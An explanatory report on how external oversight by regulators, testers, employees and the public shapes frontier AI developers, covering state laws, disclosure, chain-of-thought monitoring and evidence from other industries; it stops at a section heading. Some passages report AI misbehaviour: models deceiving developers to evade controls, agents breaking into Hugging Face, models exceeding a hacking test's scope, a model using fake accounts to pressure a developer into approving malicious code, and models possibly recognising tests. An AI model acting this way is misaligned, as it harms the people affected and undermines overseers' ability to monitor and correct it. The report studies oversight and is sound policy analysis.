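# How external oversight by regulators and the public changes the behaviour of frontier AI developers

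## Who oversees frontier AI developers and how outside pressure reaches them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. External oversight is the scrutiny of such a company by people it does not employ or control, such as regulators, courts, independent testers, journalists, customers and voters. Employees also become part of this oversight when they take what they know to an agency or a newspaper, even though the company pays them. None of these people can build a model more safely themselves, but they can change what a developer stands to gain or lose. When a developer changes its conduct for that reason, without anyone ordering it to, this is called indirect influence.

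The case for oversight starts with the incentives to release risky models. The developer keeps most of the gain, in revenue, market share and prestige, but if the model helps someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it gives even a well-meaning company a reason to take more risk than the public would choose. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds a model back for another month of tests bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit.

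The people who would bear the harm know much less about a model than its developer does. The developer ran the training, holds the unreleased versions and sees how the model behaves in internal use. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Governments then face what they call an evidence dilemma, in which writing rules too early may entrench policies that do not work and waiting too long may leave society exposed.

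### From evidence to changed conduct

For outside pressure to make a model or a company safer, five things have to happen.

1. Evidence of a risk exists.
2. An outsider obtains it.
3. The outsider understands it and believes it.
4. The outsider can impose a cost on the developer or confer a benefit.
5. The developer changes its conduct, and not only its statements.

Outside pressure could fail at several points if an invented company, Larkfield, built a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospital drug pumps. Larkfield may never test for that skill, so there would be no result for anyone to discover. Or its security team may run the test, get an alarming result and leave it in an internal memo. If an engineer sends the memo to a state agency, an official with no background in software security may mistake it for the usual boasting about powerful models and file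 it. A better-prepared official may understand the memo but find that no statute covers the case and that the hospitals have signed five-year contracts. Even if the agency can fine Larkfield, the company can pay, announce a new safety board and ship the model with the skill intact.

Any one of these failures is enough to break the chain, so it is weaker than it looks. If each link held seven times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. In practice the links affect one another. An agency that can demand documents finds it easier to obtain evidence, while a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to run the test at all. Larkfield might also fix the model before anyone outside has heard of the problem, because it expects the memo to leak. Such influence is real but hard to see because it produces no public event.

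### How influence differs from an order

The main alternative to indirect influence is a licence, under which a developer may not release a model until it has satisfied a regulator. Under indirect influence, developers can release by default, and outsiders have to find a reason to object. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to requiring a licence. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, says the bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deployment, so that officials can judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" are.

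Current frontier AI laws in the United States mostly work indirectly. They require developers to publish information, file reports and keep their commitments, but let them choose their own safety measures. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the judgement to buyers. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

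That is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but the comparison with securities is weaker. An investor who reads a bad prospectus can decline to buy, and loses his own money if he buys anyway. A patient harmed in an AI-assisted attack on a hospital had no such choice, so disclosure about catastrophic risk protects people like that patient only if someone else acts on it for them.

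### The overseers and their powers

Legislatures set developers' legal duties, and their committees can call executives to testify. Developers file the required paperwork with the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois, and a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. New York's office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's agency mainly collects and reviews reports, and may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask a developer for information and for access to a model so that it can run its own tests.

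State attorneys general sue developers over violations of state AI laws. On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Courts impose the penalties, and in ordinary lawsuits they can also award damages and force developers to make internal documents public. Private citizens cannot sue over a breach of the RAISE Act itself, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, though they keep any other legal claims they had.

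A different group produces and checks evidence. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced models. Private testers, such as the non-profit METR, do similar work. Independent auditors check a developer's claims or its compliance against a stated standard. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that New York has added a university centre at Binghamton to evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety policies. Testers can publish an alarming result or decline to vouch for a model, but they cannot impose fines.

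Employees can report problems, refuse work or resign. California's law forbids retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these employees can themselves sue if the company punishes them. Journalists can bring specialists' findings to the public. Customers can buy elsewhere or write safety terms into contracts, investors can withhold money, and voters can support politicians who take up the issue.

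Few of these overseers can gather evidence about a developer, understand it and act on it without help. METR can produce and interpret evidence but cannot impose penalties. An attorney general can seek a penalty but may never hear of the test result. A newspaper can publish a document to millions of readers even if its reporters only partly understand it. Outside pressure therefore depends a good deal on these organisations passing information to one another. When they don't, neither a capable tester nor a powerful prosecutor may be able to influence the developer.

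### What the main laws require

Three American states and the European Union have imposed duties on frontier developers. The Illinois dates below come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The European dates come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff.

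| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Code from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more |
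| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |

The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. The three states place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

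The state laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe what safeguards the company applies and how it sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and handles the risks of internal deployment (its own use of the model inside the company). The developer can choose where to set the thresholds, but if it breaks its own framework, it breaks the law and risks a fine. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

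Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Most companies already publish a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Under the statute, it can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

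Other information goes only to the state. About every three months, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, committing a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the agency must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

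California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. The category for stolen frontier model weights, for example, applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The European code covers stolen weights more broadly, giving a developer five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list getting sufficient information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

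New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, follows California's model but gives developers less time to report incidents. They have 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe an incident occurred, so they cannot wait until they finish investigating. All three states set a separate 24-hour limit for alerting an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also register with DIGIT, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026. This includes companies headquartered outside New York if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model partly in the state. Kodama and Chen add that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California.

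Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, copied most of this and added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before enactment, set the same starting date for publishing a framework, a year after the law takes effect.

In the EU, the AI Act binds every company that has put a model above the threshold on the market, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out steps by which a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act, and it may face more requests for information. The code covers testing in more detail than the American laws do. It states that evaluators should have adequate access, which may include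 versions of a model with few safeguards, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. Outside evaluators should also test a new model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer.

It is unclear how long the state laws will stand. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft that would apply the states' approach nationwide and override certain state laws for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The industry is not uniformly opposed to the state laws, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared state model as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according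 to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Telling whether pressure caused a change

A developer that adds a safeguard after a new law or a scandal may have planned it anyway. Four tests help to show whether outside pressure influenced the decision or the timing was a coincidence.

Timing is the easiest to check. The change should come after the pressure began, or after the company could see it coming, and the company should not have been making it already. California's legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already created and published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of a framework in January 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything. A passage on internal deployment that first appeared in late 2025 would be stronger evidence. Timing will also be little help in separating the effects of the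 next laws, New York's and Illinois's, because they take effect on the same day.

The company's stated reason is also evidence, but it is weak evidence. A firm may credit its values for a step that its lawyers demanded, or blame regulators for a delay caused by engineering problems. The statement deserves more weight when it embarrasses the company, or when lying would have serious consequences for it. SB 53 helps a little because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

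Comparing a developer with others not under the same pressure helps show whether the pressure changed its behaviour. If they all made the same change at about the same time, a new technique or a shared scare is the more likely explanation. Clean comparisons are rare because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in many ways. Meta refused to sign the European code, but the AI Act binds it regardless, so comparing Meta with the signatories isolates only the effect of signing. The $500 million revenue threshold allows another comparison, but the firms on either side of it differ in much besides their legal duties.

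It takes time to see whether a safeguard lasts. A safeguard has more likely become part of how a company works if it survives a change of management and a tight race with a rival. If the developer drops it once hearings end and reporters move on, it was probably a response to that attention, though the developer may instead have dropped it because better evidence showed that it did nothing. Outsiders can start investigating by reading the reasons developers publish for changing their frameworks.

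## How regulators and the public learn about AI risks

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. The company decides which tests to run, which results to publish and who else may examine the model. Laws now require companies to disclose some of this information, and testers, researchers and employees supply more. But outsiders learn more from nearly all these sources about the models a company sells than about the ones it uses only in-house.

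### What developers publish

System cards are the most informative public source, and a good one shows how well a model did at tasks that could help a hacker or a weapon-maker. But the developer writes the card and designs and runs most of the tests. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the companies grade their own work.

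Until recently, developers also chose whether and when to publish a card. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results for it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, though arguably it had not promised to do so on the day of release. California has since required developers to publish a transparency report no later than launch.

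Requiring AI developers to produce a document is easier than ensuring that it is useful. A reviewer quoted in Transformer studied the biological-risk results for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the relevant skill.

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety framework, but they can't tell from the framework alone whether staff are following it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the companies' safety work, considers most frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

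### Whether a model's written reasoning can still be monitored

Some of the newest disclosures concern a safeguard that may be becoming less reliable. Many frontier models work through a problem before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Developers can have another AI read this text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. OpenAI has said that such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had it been running.

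Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, name five conditions for this to work:

1. The model needs to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text matches the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor notices harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions would.

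For each condition, the paper proposes something a developer could report, such as a legibility score from 0 to 4 or the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor. It also checks what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three reported fully on the fifth condition and only partly on the other four. The companies use different tests and definitions, so nobody can rank them reliably. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests without the raw text. Developers are reluctant to share it because rivals could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have shown it to METR under agreed terms.

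In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra could also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. The disclosure prompted US senator Chris Van Hollen to press OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model, but OpenAI released it anyway. Davies and Bearman see the release as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability as a safeguard. That seems right, although we can't tell from one release how much further OpenAI would have gone without outside scrutiny.

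### Models in internal use

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public. By then, they may have used the model internally for months to write code, produce training data or run safety tests. A misaligned model could skew safety research or corrupt its successor's training data during that time, with no customers using it who might notice the fault.

Developers have disclosed little about how they use their own models to develop AI. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of that model's own development. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collected these examples and found no standard way of reporting such use. California's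 quarterly summaries and the European code both cover this use, but neither California nor the EU specifies what developers have to disclose.

Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that developers should answer about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. These include whether models work without human steering for seconds, hours or days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool the company's monitors. With honest answers, an outsider could estimate how much damage a faulty model might do before anyone stopped it.

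Developers have reasons to withhold this information. It could expose their research plans to rivals, and news that one company had moved computing power into internal research could push others to follow. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. This would protect most trade secrets, but a developer could still face embarrassment and an investigation if it admitted that its models run for days with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding such problems early is in the developer's own interest, but if companies generally agreed, they would presumably already be telling regulators much more.

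Even an honest company can only report the risks it knows about, but outside testers can find some that it has missed. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Risk reports or safety cases

Safety researchers disagree about what form this kind of disclosure should take. A developer can write a safety case, arguing that a system is acceptably safe, or a risk report, collecting the evidence for and against serious risk. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research argues for risk reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*.

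His ideal report would cover security incidents, misbehaviour by models, the company's record of keeping its commitments, the views of its staff, and any danger that the evidence is too thin to rule out. It would not need to state an overall level of risk. Reviewers with no financial tie to the company would ask for more information where they needed it, check the redactions and say publicly whether the company had removed anything important.

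His main worry about safety cases is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so. He expects the company would go ahead even if they failed to show that it was safe, so they would also be under pressure to make the safety case look good. He doubts that companies will write safety cases that hold up against the dangers he fears most, and if they don't, readers will need the underlying evidence anyway. Checking only whether a company complied with its own safety policy would not be enough, because current policies are so weak and vague.

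Greenblatt also presents the argument against his own view, that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence will be sparse, and a company can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. Readers may then take a thin risk report as a sign that there is no compelling evidence of danger, and let the company carry on. If the company had to produce a safety case and couldn't, people would have a reason to demand that it stop.

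He agrees about where the burden lies, but he doesn't expect a failed safety case to cause much of a reaction. He thinks the more likely result is many bad safety cases. As a compromise, he proposes including the safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticize it.

The choice depends on what happens to a developer whose safety case fails. If a regulator can refuse a licence, it can enforce the burden of proof, and the objection to risk reports is strong. Under the American state laws, a developer can publish a poor safety case and release the model the same day, so Greenblatt's argument is stronger for now. Anthropic has tried something close to his proposal. Charnock and colleagues describe how the company gave METR internal material for a report on the risk of sabotage by its models and answered METR's questions about it.

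### Confidential filings and incident reports

A developer can tell a regulator things it would not tell a rival, and the regulator then controls who else learns them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments, independent experts and other developers all see what a company knows about risks and safeguards, but that only governments see details of current and upcoming training runs. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive information only if they shared their own. Several contributors to the paper worked at Google DeepMind, so at least some people in the industry thought the idea workable.

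California's system is narrower. Outside scientists can check the quarterly summaries of internal risk only if the state shares them, so a vague summary may go unchallenged.

Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report near misses, meaning harms that almost happened, because people can learn from a failure before it kills anyone. In most cases, California requires developers to report an incident only after it causes harm, even if someone has stolen a model's weights.

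Volunteers and international bodies also keep public records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. Higher counts may result from more dangerous AI systems, wider use or more reporting. Kolt and colleagues point out that these databases cover tangible harm from systems already in use. They won't include a near miss inside a developer's offices unless someone discloses it.

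### What government testers found

External testers can check a developer's claims by using the model themselves. But the developer usually gives them access voluntarily, and it decides which models they see, how early they see them and how many safeguards to switch off.

The best-documented results come from July 2025, when CAISI, the American testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but it then built an attack that worked about half the time. The product was already public. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and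 UK AISI* (2025).

From May to August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for biological harm. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of models with some protections removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's configuration, retraining some of its filters and correcting how it enforced its policies. By OpenAI's account, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger at the end.

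Government testers found several ways around the filters that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. According to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one attack exposed a deeper problem, so it redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

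Both companies had an interest in looking open and quick to respond. NIST, the US standards agency, and UK AISI confirmed the joint work but referred readers to the companies' own posts for details, so the public heard about the faults that the companies chose to describe. These cases are good evidence that government testers find things that developers miss, but weaker evidence that outside pressure works, because OpenAI doesn't want security holes in its products either. A fault that takes months to fix and holds up a release would be a harder test of that pressure.

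In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after officials found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. This report relies on Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani site's summary of other press reports, for the link between the discovery and the ban, so that link should be treated with some caution.

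The tests have also become harder to run and interpret. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a hacking test. OpenAI responded with plans for clearer rules on when to stop a test and whom to notify. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code during an AISI evaluation. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may explain the improvement, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. If they did, their good results are weak evidence of how they behave outside tests, including inside the company.

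Testers can also lose their access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, though it had given access to American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. AISI is one of the most capable public testers, but it had no power to require access. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. By 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had relayed reports that both companies would withhold further models from the institute. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but this is unconfirmed.

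### Employees and outside researchers

Employees can fill the largest gap in what regulators and the public know, because they see unreleased models, internal memos and arguments about whether to launch. An employee who speaks up chooses what to disclose and takes most of the risk. They may know only one part of the company, and outsiders often can't verify their account without documents. Legal protection makes employees more likely to come forward.

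Academics and other independent researchers choose their own questions and publish without asking the developer. Davies and Bearman mention one such study, in which Mayne and colleagues tested from the outside how faithfully 18 frontier models explained their own behaviour. But these researchers mostly have only the access a paying customer gets. Help Net Security notes that companies now release most leading models through an interface they control and rarely share their training code. Outsiders may therefore find a fault in a product without being able to trace its cause, and they can't study a model that the company hasn't released.

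### What silence tells outsiders

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a company leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, companies with good news will publish it even without a disclosure requirement, and buyers will assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

Suppose five AI companies have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know the five scores but not which company got which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer. A company can keep its score secret but can't lie about it.

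1. If all five stay silent, buyers expect a score of 50 from each.
2. The companies with 90 and 70 do better by publishing.
3. The other three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too.
4. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes.
5. Only the company with 10 is left, and buyers can work out its score.

This result depends on many conditions, one of which is that publishing takes little from a company. Suppose publishing uses up staff time and gives away secrets worth 25 points in total. The company with 50 points would be left with 25 if it published. If it stays silent, buyers treat it as a 30, the average of the bottom three companies, so it doesn't publish. Buyers can then no longer tell a mediocre company from a dangerous one.

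Buyers must also know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, companies with bad results can stay silent. Suppose the example also includes five companies, of the same mixed quality, that never took the test. Publishing is free again, but an untested company can't prove that it has no result, so buyers can't tell it apart from the tested companies that scored 30 and 10 and said nothing. The seven silent companies average about 41, so buyers rate even the worst one at about 41. A developer can also say "we haven't tested for that", which is hard to disprove, and some developers may avoid testing so that they can say it truthfully.

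Dye's problem is most severe for internal deployment. If people don't know that a model exists, they can't draw any conclusion from a company's silence about it.

Disclosures can influence developers only if people read them and care about the contents. A business choosing between two models may compare prices and speed and never open a system card. Even a careful buyer has limited reason to worry about a risk that falls mainly on strangers, so buyers may not react if a company fails to disclose it.

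### Scoring companies in public

Publishing a ranking is one way to put pressure on companies to disclose more. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. They ask 100 questions about each company's main model and give the company a point for each question it has disclosed enough to answer. In the 2025 round, 34 questions covered how the company built the model, 30 covered the model itself and its risks, and 36 covered its distribution and use. The questions include whether the company names outside bodies that tested the model before release and whether it explains how it protects whistleblowers.

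| Round | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' own search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that scoring companies gets them to disclose more. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues ran that round about six months after the first, with the same 100 questions, but this time they asked the companies to submit reports. On average, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Some of the information was easy to provide, such as a statement that the company employed no human workers to create training data. Still, the companies released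 it because the researchers asked for it and were going to publish the scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen almost to its original level. Part of the fall is due to changes in method, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The Brazilian business magazine Exame rightly warned readers to treat the comparison with care in its report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

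Adding new companies doesn't explain why the old ones' scores fell, however. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions could account for the small drops, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta's, which was from 60 to 31 according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't submit a report this time. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use in 2025, after publishing both in 2024.

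Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle for transparency, although Grossman and Milgrom's account of silence implies that leading companies would compete to disclose more. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain little from a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, and the three most open companies all had business customers as their main market. Business buyers may ask more questions than the public does.

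A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model is safe. Many of the points concern training data, energy use or working conditions, which matter for other reasons, and a company can earn a point for publishing a risk threshold that is far too lax. The index also provides little information about models in internal use. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about, including training data and computing power, and they ask whether governments should require it.

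## What mandatory disclosure has done in other industries

American companies have had to label certain ingredients in food and drugs since 1906 and disclose their finances to investors since the 1930s. Later laws required disclosure of pollution, tap water quality and mine accidents. Economists have measured the effects of some of these rules, and their results are the best guide we have to what the AI disclosure laws may do.

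### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies from the United States and abroad. It concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

Fung and colleagues call the process by which a successful disclosure policy works the "action cycle". First, users routinely take the new information into account in their decisions. Then disclosers routinely take the users' changed choices into account in their own. Fung and colleagues call the information "embedded" when it has reached that point.

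Diners can easily use a hygiene grade posted in a restaurant window. They see it as they arrive, understand the letter A and can go elsewhere. Whether the grade leads to a cleaner kitchen depends on the owner, who has to notice that he is losing customers, work out that the grade is the reason, and find that cleaning the kitchen costs less than losing them. If he blames a new competitor, he may cut his prices instead. He may also find a way to improve the grade without improving the kitchen, much as some hospitals responded to published death rates by avoiding the sickest patients.

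A system card would fit the first half better if, say, a hospital's purchasing officer had to read it before signing a contract.

### Moving information to where people will see it

In 2010 Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The US mine-safety agency already published every mine's record online. In 2017 Hans Christensen and three other economists found that safety citations at the affected mines fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, compared with mines whose owners were exempt from the rule. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the mines changed how they worked and not only how they kept records. A disaster that killed 29 miners in West Virginia had prompted the law, so inspectors may also have been watching the large owners more closely.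 The economists concluded that the wider circulation of the records was the better explanation.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found an even larger effect in a 2008 study of 517 Massachusetts water utilities from 1990 to 2003. A federal rule of the late 1990s made utilities report to their customers each year on contaminants and violations, and those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households. Violations at these larger utilities fell by 30 to 44 percent relative to smaller ones, and the more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent. The utilities test their own water, so some of the improvement could come from changes in how they test. But hardly anyone can change water supplier, so if most of the improvement is real, customers can have influence even without an alternative. Complaints and local politics, or managers' fear of them, presumably took the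 place of lost sales.

James Hamilton's 1995 study of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that US factories release, measured how investors reacted to disclosure but not whether factories then polluted less. The government published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton compared each company's share price that day with what its usual relationship to the market would predict, and found that the companies lost $4.1 million in value on average. Investors had evidently learned something from the figures. Reported releases fell in the following years, but this may not mean that disclosure reduced pollution, because factories supplied their own figures and Congress tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990.

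### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, can inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above an unannounced cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. An employer with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, except that local reporters are more likely to hear about the larger penalty. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares cases just above and below the cutoff to measure how publicity about one employer affects others.

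Disclosure has had a large effect on workplace safety. In a draft of his paper, Johnson (2017) reported that after a press release about one workplace's safety violations, other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73 percent. For comparison, he cites an estimate that an inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Inspections prompted by a death or serious injury also became rarer nearby, so employers were improving safety and not just their paperwork.

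Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match one press release. The draft put the number at "at least 40", so it probably depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. The fall in violations is the firmer result, but inspectors only count violations at workplaces they visit, and a press release may change which ones they visit. Johnson addresses this in an appendix that includes estimates for inspections OSHA had planned in advance.

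The pattern across the country suggests that employers improved more from fear of their own workers than from fear of inspections or newspapers. Compliance improved where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not where unions were weak. In slides for a 2022 talk, Johnson added that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local news might make press releases less effective.

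Publicity also prompts more whistleblowing. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used the same cutoff and found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The rise was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or when the news covered it. The tips led to more inspections, which found more violations.

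AI employees are scarce and well paid, so they may have the kind of bargaining power that mattered in these studies. But California has no close equivalent to the press release, because its yearly incident reports will not name companies. A lawsuit by the attorney general would name the company, but few lawsuits are likely in an industry with a handful of firms.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

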